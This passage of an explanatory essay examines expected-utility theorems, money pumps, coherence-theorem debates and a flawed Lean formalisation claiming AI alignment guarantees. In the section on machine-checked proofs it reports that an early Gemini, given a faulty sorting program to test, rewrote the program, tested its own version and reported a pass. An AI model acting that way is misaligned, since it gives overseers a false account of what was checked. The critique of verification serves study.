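5. *Show that utilities average.* Take any lottery p and replace each outcome x in it with the gamble M(u(x)). By independence, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent, and transitivity links the replacements together. Only b and w are now left, and the total chance of b is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all the outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x. This sum is the expected utility of p, or EU(p) for short. So p ∼ M(EU(p)). Two lotteries then compare in the same way as their matching gambles, by transitivity, and step 2 implies that the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

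Suppose that the traveller is indifferent between Rome and a 0.7 chance of Paris, with the village otherwise. Then Rome has utility 0.7. An even chance of Rome or the village has expected utility 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so the traveller must prefer a 0.4 chance of Paris, which has expected utility 0.4. The axioms and the one answer about Rome imply this preference, so nobody has to ask the traveller about it.

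The converse is easier to prove. If an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Mixing p and q with the same r multiplies the difference in their expected utilities by α without changing its sign, so independence holds. Continuity follows because a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in expected utility.

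### What the utility function is

The choice of 1 for Paris and 0 for the village was ours. Suppose that v is another function whose expected value represents the same preferences. Rome is as good as M(0.7), so v(Rome) must equal 0.7 × v(Paris) + 0.3 × v(village). The same goes for every outcome x:

v(x) = v(w) + u(x) × (v(b) − v(w))

Choosing v(b) and v(w) fixes every other value, which is why mathematicians call the utility function unique up to scale and zero point. Li offers 5 for Paris, 3.5 for Rome and 1 for the village as another scale for the same traveller, but Rome should be 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8. A traveller who valued Rome at 3.5 would trade it for a 0.625 chance of Paris, and so would have different preferences.

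The theorem ends in "can be represented as" rather than "computes" because the proof starts from the preferences and builds the function out of them. The 0.7 therefore doesn't explain why the traveller chose Rome over a 0.6 chance of Paris, since it is our record of choices like that one.

An agent could make the same choices by a different calculation. A program could give Paris a score of 10, Rome about 5.01 and the village 1, then raise each score to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The even chance of Rome or the village comes to 5.01^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.24, and the 0.4 chance of Paris comes to 10^0.4, or about 2.51, so the program chooses the chance of Paris, as before. Its choices always match those of expected utility, because each utility is the base-10 logarithm of a score, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the scores. The program never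 computes an average utility, but an observer who saw only its choices could not tell which calculation it was using.

### Removing completeness

We can find out what an axiom contributes by looking for an agent that violates it but satisfies the other three, much as Lobachevsky's geometry drops Euclid's axiom about parallels but keeps most of the others.

Suppose a traveller judges holidays by their food and their museums and has no view on how to weigh the two. Paris scores 1 on both, the village scores 0 on both, and Rome scores 0.8 for food and 0.6 for museums. The traveller prefers one lottery to another only when its average score is higher on both counts, and is indifferent only when the averages are equal on both. These preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. The traveller prefers Rome to a lottery with a 0.5 chance of Paris and otherwise the village, but prefers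 the lottery to Rome if the chance of Paris is 0.9. If the chance is from 0.6 to 0.8, the traveller neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them.

The traveller has a preferential gap between Rome and a 0.7 chance of Paris, which is a lack of preference that a small improvement to one option need not end. If they were indifferent, they would prefer a 0.71 chance of Paris to Rome, but they don't. The proof therefore fails at the end of step 3, which uses completeness to infer indifference from the fact that neither option is better. No single point on the ruler is exactly as good as Rome, and there is instead a range of points where the traveller prefers neither option.

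A weaker result holds without completeness. The economist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, showed in 1962 that under a suitable form of continuity, an agent with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that agrees with all its strict preferences. For our traveller, the average of the two scores is such a function, and it gives Rome 0.7. But it also ranks a 0.71 chance of Paris above Rome, a preference the traveller doesn't have. Describing the traveller's preferences exactly requires both scores. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the general result in 2004, using a stronger continuity axiom. An agent whose preferences may be incomplete corresponds to a set of utility functions, and it likes p at least as much as q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in the set. The usual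 theorem is the special case in which one function is enough.

### Removing transitivity

Without transitivity, an agent can prefer Paris to Rome, Rome to the village, and the village to Paris. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy u(Paris) > u(Rome) > u(village) > u(Paris).

A doubter might suspect that the other three axioms already exclude such circles, but they don't. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the amounts by which lottery p gives more probability than lottery q to Paris, Rome and the village. Consider an agent that prefers p to q when the product

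(d₁ − d₂) × (d₂ − d₃) × (d₃ − d₁)

is positive, prefers q when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero. For Paris against Rome, the differences are 1, −1 and 0, so the product is 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2, and the agent prefers Paris. Rome against the village and the village against Paris also give 2.

The preferences are complete, because every product is positive, negative or zero. Independence holds because mixing p and q with the same third lottery multiplies each difference by α, and so multiplies the product by α³ without changing its sign. Continuity holds because small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the product. This example shows that transitivity does not follow from the other axioms, so anyone who uses the theorem needs a separate reason to assume it.

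### Removing independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against independence. In the version usually told today, a person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

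Many people choose A, because they would rather be certain of a fortune, and then D, because 10% and 11% look much the same and $5 million is far more than $1 million. No utility function allows both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.10 × u($5m)

and so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m). Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m), which is the opposite.

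The conflict comes from independence alone. A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing it in both with an 89% chance of nothing turns them into C and D. An agent that satisfies independence cannot let the shared part affect its choice, so if it prefers A to B, it must prefer C to D.

An agent can make the Allais choices and still satisfy the other three axioms. Suppose it scores each lottery by squaring the chance of getting at least $1 million, then adding half the square of the chance of getting $5 million. A scores 1 and B scores 0.9801 + 0.005 = 0.9851, while C scores 0.0121 and D scores 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so the agent picks A and D. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it gives every lottery a number and picks the higher one, and they are continuous because the squares change smoothly. This is an example of rank-dependent utility, a family of theories that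 the economist John Quiggin began in 1982. The agent maximises its score, but that score isn't an expected utility, so the claim that an agent always acts to maximise some quantity is weaker than the theorem's conclusion.

### Removing continuity

Suppose an agent always chooses the lottery with the lower chance of death, however small the difference, and chooses the one that pays more on average only when the chances of death are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

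The agent prefers $10 to $5 and $5 to death, but no gamble between $10 and death beats a sure $5, even if the risk of death is one in a trillion. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence, but no utility function represents them. A utility function would have to give $10 a higher utility than $5. However low a utility it gave death, a small enough risk of death would lower the gamble's expected utility by less than that difference, so the gamble would beat the sure $5. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity we need an ordered list of utility functions, in which a later one counts only when all the earlier ones are tied.

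A designer who wants an AI system never to accept any additional risk of a catastrophe, whatever the benefit, is asking for lexicographic preferences. An agent that satisfies all four axioms and prefers the present state of affairs to a catastrophe will accept some risk of the catastrophe for any improvement, though the risk may have to be extremely small.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

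Li's paper is mainly about a version of the theorem written in Lean 4, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs line by line). Li includes the four axioms in the definition of a preference relation, just as the definition of a group includes the group axioms, and allows only finitely many outcomes.

A successful check is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it cannot establish whether the axioms fit a given AI system, because Lean cannot measure a trained model's preferences. Li's code illustrates this with a stand-in for an agent that chooses among the shares of four companies. The code declares as an unproved axiom that the stand-in satisfies the conditions. A comment lists its utilities as 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google, but the function meant to calculate utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for everything, so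 those figures did not come from it.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) warn programmers about this in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*. Both work on formal verification and expect it to be useful for AI security, but they think people trust it for the wrong reasons. They report that it is very common to define a concept wrongly and so make a proof trivial by accident. In one example, they gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. Levine describes a similar failure in a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities, which gives a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted.

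Li's continuity axiom has a fault of this kind. The standard axiom applies when p ≻ q ≻ r. The paper's version, in both words and code, applies when p ≿ q, q ≿ r and p ≻ r, so it also covers the case where q is the same lottery as p. If p and q are both Paris and r is the village, the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be better than Paris. But Li correctly proves from independence that Paris is better than every such gamble. So no agent that prefers Paris to the village can satisfy the printed axioms. Since the same reasoning applies to any two lotteries, only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy them.

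The theorem is still true of those agents, and a proof assistant would accept it, but it does not apply to agents that want something. Li presents the new wording as a gain in precision. Trying to find at least one interesting agent that satisfies all the axioms would have exposed the problem. The paper reports checking that agents with a utility function satisfy them, but the code it prints for this check tests only independence. The fix is to require strict preference throughout, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom does, and to treat ties with the best and worst outcomes separately, as in step 3 above.

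The printed proof also has a gap at step 5, where utilities average, which is where the reader most needs the proof. Li's appendix constructs the utility function in detail, with the Lean commands alongside, but for step 5 it only outlines in English how the proof "would continue". The mathematics of that step is standard and not in doubt, but the outline leaves open whether a machine checked the whole theorem.

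### The claims about aligned AI

Li also claims that the formalisation helps with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and promises "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes". The code defines an aligned AI as one whose preferences satisfy the axioms and meet some further conditions. Even if we repair the continuity axiom, these conditions do not have the effects Li claims.

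The safety condition requires that, for any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there is a lottery the AI likes at least as much. Every agent meets this condition, because it likes any lottery at least as much as that same lottery. Even an AI that wanted a catastrophe more than anything else would meet it, so the condition puts no bound on the chance of catastrophe.

The condition on deference to people has the comparison backwards. Li explains in English that if people prefer p to any r whenever they prefer q to it, the AI should prefer p to q. The code swaps p and q in the first half of that condition. Suppose people prefer Paris to the village and their preferences are transitive. Then whenever they prefer the village to something, they also prefer Paris to it, so the code's condition requires the AI to like the village at least as much as Paris. An AI that wanted the exact opposite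 of what people want would therefore count as deferring to them, and one that shared their preferences would not.

The paper also claims to prove that AI systems that learn what people want from examples will satisfy "core rationality axioms". But the code declares this claim as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and the axiom covers only completeness and transitivity. A section on safe exploration defines a safe policy as one that takes only actions with a safety score above a threshold. The user supplies the scores, and nothing in the code connects them to whether an action would hurt anyone.

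Dougherty and von Hippel's essay covers several of these mistakes in general terms. They recommend that an expert look for axioms that an AI system has slipped into a proof, since the software will confirm the theorem even if the proof relies on them. They add that proof assistants have bugs too. When they wrote, the proof assistant Agda had 74 closed and 9 open reports of ways to prove a falsehood. Such bugs matter if a system is trying to cheat, but none of the faults in Li's definitions depends on one. Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (2026) sensibly proposes that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question.

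The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes four things: the property we want, the specification meant to ensure it, the program that implements the specification, and what happens in the world. A proof about preferences applies only to the specification. For a claim about AI, we also need experiments to find out whether training produced a system that fits the specification, and whether that system behaves the same way once people use it.

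### Putting other agents in the AI's place

An argument that relies on the expected utility theorem needs a reason for each of the four axioms. (The fourth check covers whether the usual reasons are good.) A quick way to find missing reasons is to put each agent described above in the AI's place and see which sentence of the argument rules it out.

Even if an advanced AI notices that circular preferences waste its resources and removes them, it will not necessarily maximise expected utility. The waste is a reason for transitivity, but the conclusion also needs the other three axioms, which the argument simply assumes. Transitivity excludes the agent that prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to the village and the village to Paris. It does not exclude the traveller who cannot weigh food against museums, the agent that makes the Allais choices, or the agent that puts avoiding death before everything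 else. None of these three has circular preferences, yet no expected utility function represents any of them.

Arguments often use one word, such as "consistent", for all four axioms, which makes this hard to see. The argument depends on the claims that a very capable system would have a preference between every two options and that it would accept a tiny risk of death for $5. Denying either claim doesn't sound odd, but denying that the system would be "consistent" does.

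## Reading what the other cited theorems say

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has no premise about dominated strategies, so it cannot establish step 1 of the argument about AI. Writers who defend step 1 usually cite several other theorems. The third check is to write each of these as a conditional and compare it with step 1, which is the conditional "if an agent is not liable to pursue dominated strategies, then it is representable as maximising expected utility". A theorem that proves this must have the avoidance of dominated strategies in its "if" clause and expected utility in its "then" clause. Anything more in the "if" clause is an extra premise that these writers have to defend.

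| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows | What step 1 still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | complete and transitive preferences among all possible acts, with further axioms | probabilities and utilities represent the preferences | a link between the axioms and dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | complete and transitive preferences among propositions, with further axioms | probabilities and utilities represent the preferences, though not always uniquely | the same link |
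| de Finetti | the agent will buy or sell bets at prices equal to its degrees of belief | no set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if those degrees of belief fit the laws of probability | some constraint on preferences |
| Cox | degrees of belief are numbers that combine by fixed rules, with technical conditions | the degrees of belief are probabilities on another scale | some mention of preferences and of losses |
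| Wald | a numerical loss for each policy in each possible state of the world, with technical conditions | every undominated policy has the lowest average loss under some probabilities, or is a limit of such policies | a reason to think that one numerical scale measures everything the agent cares about |

### Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey

Savage's theorem of 1954 derives probabilities from an agent's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's takes them as given. The preferences are among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leaves you dry and encumbered whether or not it rains. If you would rather bet on rain than on a home victory for the same prize, you consider rain more likely. When preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique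 up to scale and zero point.

Savage's theorem requires a very long list of preferences. The economist Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that its axioms concern an agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison, and that some of the axioms have no content for a finite collection of options. The agent must rank even acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves you soaked if the day is dry.

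The theorem of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, from the 1960s, drops the distinction between acts and states. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome learning that they are true, and its own actions are among those propositions. One axiom requires that if two propositions exclude each other, the news that one or the other is true ranks between them. The theorem also needs propositions that we can keep dividing into finer ones without end. Even then, the same preferences can often fit more than one probability function.

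Both theorems have completeness and transitivity among their axioms, and neither includes a claim about losses. They prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is representable. They don't establish what would happen to an agent whose preferences violate the axioms.

### The Dutch book theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the idea in the 1930s to connect degrees of belief, or credences, to the laws of probability.

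Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.20 together and exactly one of them pays out $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the agent would instead sell the two tickets to a bookmaker for 80 cents in all and have to pay out $1.

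De Finetti proved that a Dutch book is possible in exactly these cases. In Andrews's statement of the theorem, a finite list of credences avoids sure loss if and only if we can extend it to a probability function. Andrews also measures how badly a list fails as the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar staked. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, this is 10 cents.

This theorem does connect coherence to a sure loss, but only the coherence of beliefs. An agent with circular preferences among holidays, which no utility function can represent, might still assign credences of 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain. No bookmaker could make a Dutch book against those credences.

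The usual argument from the Dutch book theorem takes the agent's preferences for granted. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew separates its premises in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018). One is the theorem itself, another is that credences fix the prices an agent ought to pay for bets, and a third is that credences are irrational if they require an agent to choose a dominated option. Pettigrew also assumes that the agent is neutral about risk and values every extra pound equally, and he grants that neither assumption is realistic.

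Brian Hedden, another philosopher, rejects the premise about prices. He thinks an agent should weigh each outcome by its credence in that outcome, even if its credences are incoherent. Our agent would then refuse the rain ticket at 60 cents, because it would expect to gain 0.6 × 40 cents and lose 0.6 × 60 cents, a net loss of 12 cents. It would refuse the other ticket for the same reason, and the Dutch book would fail.

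Pettigrew replies that such an agent makes a different mistake. Given a choice between $1.10 for certain and a ticket that pays $1.00 if it rains and $1.01 if it does not, the agent values the certain sum at 1.10 and the ticket at 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 1.01 = 1.206. So it takes the ticket, although the certain sum is larger whether or not it rains. He proves that an agent who follows Hedden's rule always ranks a dominating option higher if and only if its credences are probabilities, possibly all multiplied by the same constant. The conclusion about beliefs is therefore fairly robust, but it does not support completeness, transitivity or independence.

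### Cox's theorem and Halpern's counterexample

The physicist Richard Cox tried in 1946 to derive the laws of probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that degrees of belief are numbers that follow two rules. One rule gives the belief in "not A" from the belief in A. The other gives the belief in "A and B" from the belief in A and the belief in B given A. In ordinary probability, the first rule is to subtract from 1 and the second is to multiply. Cox concluded that any system with two such rules can be rescaled into ordinary probability, provided the rules are smooth enough.

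In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern built a system of beliefs that obeys two very smooth rules of this kind but cannot be rescaled into probability. It has only twelve possibilities, in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight, and the degree of belief in it is its share of the total weight of the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. In the first group, the weights are 3, 2 and 6. The first possibility has 3/5 of the weight of the first two, the first two have 5/11 of the weight of the group, and the first has 3/11 of it. So the rule for "and" must combine 3/5 and 5/11 into 3/11.

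| Weights in the group | What the rule for "and" must do |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | combine 3/5 and 5/11 into 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | combine 5/11 and 11/19 into 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | combine 3/11 and 11/19 into 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | combine 3/5 and 5/19 into slightly less than 3/19 |

Multiplication would give exactly 3/19 in the last row. Halpern's only departure from probability is to move a small amount of belief from the first possibility in that group to the second whenever the evidence leaves all three open.

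Combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 from the left gives 3/11 and then 3/19, while combining them from the right gives 5/19 and then slightly less than 3/19. Multiplication gives the same answer whichever pair is combined first, even on a different scale, so Halpern's beliefs cannot be rescaled probabilities. Cox's reasoning rules out such a difference only when the three numbers come from a single chain of events, each inside the next. With only twelve possibilities, there are too few chains to cover every combination, and these three numbers never occur together in one.

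Mathematicians have offered several repairs. Jeff Paris had already published a rigorous proof in 1994, using the extra assumption that chains of events come arbitrarily close to every combination of three numbers. This assumption requires infinitely many possibilities, so Paris's version does not cover a roll of two dice, as Terenin and Draper (2015) observe in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. They replace his assumption with the requirement that the theory stay consistent when we consider the same event happening again.

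In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern lists other ways to avoid the problem. One is to assume that the order of combination never matters, as Cox did at one point, but the proof then needs a further equation, which Halpern finds hard to call natural, for the rule about "not". Another is to enlarge a small set of possibilities with irrelevant ones, such as tosses of a fair coin, as Savage had also done. Halpern objects that this requires the agent to have beliefs about events it was never interested in.

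Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, starts again from four requirements, each of which preserves some feature of ordinary logic. One is that irrelevant information should not change how plausible a claim is. He derives probability for finite problems without assuming that degrees of plausibility are numbers, or even that any two of them can be compared. His result also fixes the probability of a claim as the share of the cases allowed by the evidence in which the claim is true. If we know only that A or B is true, three cases remain (both, A alone, B alone), and A has probability 2/3.

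Carnap had rejected this way of assigning probabilities because under it, observing a thousand black ravens would not raise the probability that the next raven is black. In Van Horn's system, those observations affect the probability only if the evidence includes a premise connecting the observed ravens to the next one.

Given these repairs, Halpern's counterexample is a reason to state Cox's assumptions in full, but hardly a reason to give up probability. Step 1 is little affected either way, because even a flawless version of Cox's theorem is about how beliefs fit together, and an agent could satisfy it without having any preferences.

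### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald came much closer to what step 1 requires. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), he considered a decision-maker who does not know the true state of the world and has to choose a policy, a rule for acting on whatever data come in. A policy's risk in a given state is its expected loss if that state is the true one.

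Consider a farmer choosing between three crops.

| Crop | Loss in a wet year | Loss in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0 | 10 |
| Sorghum | 10 | 0 |
| Barley | 6 | 6 |

Neither wheat nor sorghum alone dominates barley, but tossing a coin between them does, because the expected loss is then 5 in either kind of year. Barley is also never the best crop, whatever the probability of a wet year. If that probability is p, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) for wheat and 10 × p for sorghum, and one of these is always 5 or less. If barley lost only 4 in either year, no policy would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a farmer who thinks the two kinds of year equally likely.

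Wald proved that this pattern is general. Under suitable conditions, any policy that no other policy dominates has the lowest average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states, or is a limit of such policies. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one has the avoidance of dominated strategies as its premise and something very like expected utility maximization as its conclusion. The AI researcher Abram Demski recommended it to LessWrong readers on these grounds in *Complete Class* (2018), as a "more purely consequentialist foundation" for decision theory than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or Dutch books.

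The difficulty is that Wald's theorem derives the farmer's probabilities but takes the numbers in the table of losses (0, 4, 6 and 10) as given. An agent with such a table already has complete and transitive preferences among the results. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, another post defending the step from rationality to expected utility, concedes that the complete class theorem starts by assuming a utility function. The traveller who cannot weigh food against museums could not fill in the table, so the theorem does not apply to them.

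*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the theorem in modern form and notes that the probabilities may be zero for some states. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) adds that without certain compactness or continuity conditions, some undominated policies are not best under any probabilities. These conditions always hold when there are finitely many states and actions. A policy that is best under some probabilities can also be dominated if those probabilities are zero for some states. For example, a farmer certain of a wet year has no reason to choose wheat over a crop that also loses 0 in a wet year but loses 20 in a dry one, although wheat dominates that crop.

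### The dispute over "there are no coherence theorems"

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through this list in 2023 and announced the result in the title of a post, *There are no coherence theorems*. By a coherence theorem he meant one that states step 1. He argued that no cited theorem does so, and that authors had been hazy about which theorem they meant because there was none to point to. (He also argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, which the next check takes up.)

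One commenter called the title a weird thing to argue for, since there plainly are theorems about the coherence of agents, and all of them have assumptions. The commenter added that one could use the same kind of argument to write a post called "there are no voting impossibility theorems". The comparison is with Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of ranking three or more candidates from voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Arrow's result is still a theorem even though his conditions are open to question.

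This quarrel is partly about a name. If "coherence theorem" means any theorem about consistent belief or preference, there are many, and Thornley's title is wrong. He answered that the name didn't matter to his point, and that his definition was the standard one in these discussions anyway. He had good evidence for the second claim. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, says that if we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting a consistent preference ordering, the agent "must be executing dominated strategies", and that coherence theorems broadly say this.

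Thornley is right about the theorems in the table. If anything, the comparison with Arrow supports him. Careful citations of Arrow's theorem include its conditions, and citing it as proof that every voting system is unfair would overstate it. Step 1 likewise omits the condition that the agent's preferences are complete. Yudkowsky's 2017 footnote claimed only that a theorem ought to exist, which was closer to the truth than the many later references to theorems already proved.

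The argument about AI may still work despite this correction. Its defenders can restrict step 1 to agents with complete and transitive preferences, then argue separately that an advanced AI will have such preferences. Or they can look for a theorem that proves step 1 as it stands.

### Two attempts to supply the missing theorem

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post that appeared soon after Thornley's, turned step 1 into a precise conjecture and then refuted it. The setting is a one-player game with infinitely many turns. A hidden state settles everything the player is unsure of, such as how dice will fall. On each turn the player learns something and acts, and the hidden state and the actions together determine an outcome. The player's preferences between outcomes are transitive, but the player need not be able to compare every pair.

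One strategy dominates another if it gives an outcome at least as good in every hidden state and a better outcome in at least one state. A strategy maximises utility if, for some probabilities over the hidden states and some utilities that agree with the player's preferences, no strategy has a higher expected utility. The conjecture was that every strategy that does not maximise utility is dominated.

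In the counterexample, the hidden state is a whole number. The player can pass, which gives outcome 0, or play by picking a whole number. Picking the hidden number gives the bad outcome, −1, and picking any other number gives the good outcome, +1. These numbers only rank the outcomes, and the rules don't specify how bad or good they are.

Passing is undominated, because whatever number the player might have picked, there is a hidden state in which picking it loses. But passing never maximises utility. Let a be the utility lost by going from 0 to −1, and b the utility gained by going from 0 to +1. If the player picks the number k, and P(k) is the probability that k is the hidden number, then the expected advantage over passing is

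(1 − P(k)) × b − P(k) × a = b − P(k) × (a + b)

This is positive whenever P(k) is less than b/(a + b). Some k always meets that condition, because there are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Even if losing means death and winning brings only a small prize, some number is improbable enough that picking it has a higher expected utility than passing.

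A commenter objected that this definition of dominance is too strict, because a player who turns down every bet that could lose, whatever the odds, passes up easy profits. The post's author replied that a theorem cannot assume odds if it is supposed to prove that they exist.

Wald's framework leads to the opposite conclusion about the same game because of its assumptions. Suppose a and b are given from the start and the player may choose at random. If the player picks uniformly from the first N numbers, the probability of losing is at most 1/N in every hidden state. For a large enough N, picking this way has a higher expected utility than passing, whatever the hidden state, so passing is dominated. The counterexample works because the player starts with only an ordering of the outcomes.

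The author thinks the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games that last one turn, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed limit on their length. The options must also be limited in both cases, because a player who could name any whole number on the first turn would be in the same position as before. Another commenter expected undominated strategies to cluster around utility maximisation as the environment becomes richer. Nobody in the discussion found a precise version of this idea, and the author noted that even a precise version would be much weaker than step 1.

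In August 2024, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell did prove a theorem, in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. Their agent moves through a series of states, and its current state and action determine the next state. Its policy specifies what it does in each state at each time. Only the state at the final time has any value.

Their theorem is that some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, which values all final states equally. For example, a robot might be able to go from any room of a house to any other in one step, but always stay where it is. If staying put is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as valuable as the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could go to the hall but doesn't. The hall must also be at least as valuable as the kitchen, because a robot that starts in the hall stays there. The same reasoning applies to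 every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only if all rooms are equally valuable.

The general proof works backwards from the final time. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. If the policy picks A over B in one place and B over A in another, then A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, only the trivial assignment is left, in which every final state has the same value. Otherwise, Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

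The result is correct and doesn't require bookmakers or anyone trying to exploit the agent. The paper says the result extends to policies that are only approximately optimal, but calls it a toy, mainly because it contains no uncertainty. It derives values but no probabilities, and according to the paper, the proof would probably break down completely for an agent unsure of its current state.

The theorem also requires less of an agent than step 1 does. A robot that leaves the cellar for the kitchen, and otherwise never moves, passes the test, because its policy is optimal if the cellar is worth 0 and every other room is worth 1. A policy can also fail the test without being dominated. Suppose the robot that always stays put has a preferential gap between every two rooms. It never ends in a room that it likes less than another it could have reached, so it loses nothing by its own standards.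 But the theorem uses only behaviour, so the robot's choices count as evidence of ties. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post raised the related worry that the theorem already assumes an agent trying to maximise utilities assigned to outcomes.

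## Testing the reasons given for the axioms

None of the theorems cited for step 1 derives all four axioms from the avoidance of losses, so defenders of step 1 have to argue for each axiom separately. They usually do this with money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it with less than it started with. The fourth check is to find the argument for each axiom and list its assumptions. The argument supports the axiom only if those assumptions are easier to accept than the axiom.

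### A money pump against circular preferences

In Yudkowsky's version, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The diner pays a penny to swap the mushroom for pineapple.
2. The diner swaps the pineapple for onion, free of charge.
3. The diner swaps the onion for mushroom, free of charge.

The diner now has the same slice and one penny less, and would have done better to refuse every trade. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each of three swaps between job contracts. The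 professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then offer the same swaps again.

The diner has to care enough about toppings to pay a penny. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that some preferences are too weak for this, and asks the reader to imagine a stronger one. He adds that the penny can stand for time spent swapping, so nobody needs to profit.

It matters more that the diner did not foresee the later trades. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. But a diner who looks ahead can escape this pump. If the penny is due at the third swap instead of the first, the diner can use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back from it. At the third swap, the diner would pay the penny to get mushroom instead of onion.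 Accepting the second swap therefore leads to mushroom and a lost penny, which the diner likes less than pineapple. So the diner accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and eats pineapple at no cost.

A different series of offers catches even this diner:

1. Pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice, and get no more offers.
2. After refusing that, swap the mushroom for onion, and get no more offers.
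3. After refusing that too, swap the mushroom for pineapple.

A diner who refused all three offers would keep the mushroom for free, but this diner would take the pineapple at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and the diner would take the onion. So the first offer is a choice between getting the onion and paying a penny to have the mushroom. The diner pays, because they prefer mushroom to onion by more than a penny.

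Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) explain in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that earlier pumps of this kind relied on the questionable assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. The three offers above avoid this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson raises the price above $1 million with a longer series of the same kind.

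### What the improved pump assumes

The improved pump works only on an agent that follows what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the right choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, whatever it has already turned down. A diner who resolved at the start to refuse all three offers, and did so, would lose nothing. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection, arguing that an agent that knows about the pump can choose something it likes less along the way for the sake of the final outcome. To keep the resolution, though, the diner must pass up pineapple at the third offer while preferring it to mushroom. Gustafsson thinks that such resolute agents face other problems.

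The diner could also escape by treating "mushroom less a penny, when I could have had it free" as a worse outcome than plain "mushroom less a penny". If agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices breaks an axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This blocks the escape, but the argument then relies on a judgement about what is rational before it has established one.

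So the pump's conclusion, that preferences should not run in a circle, depends on at least these assumptions about the agent:

- It will give up something of value for a swap it prefers.
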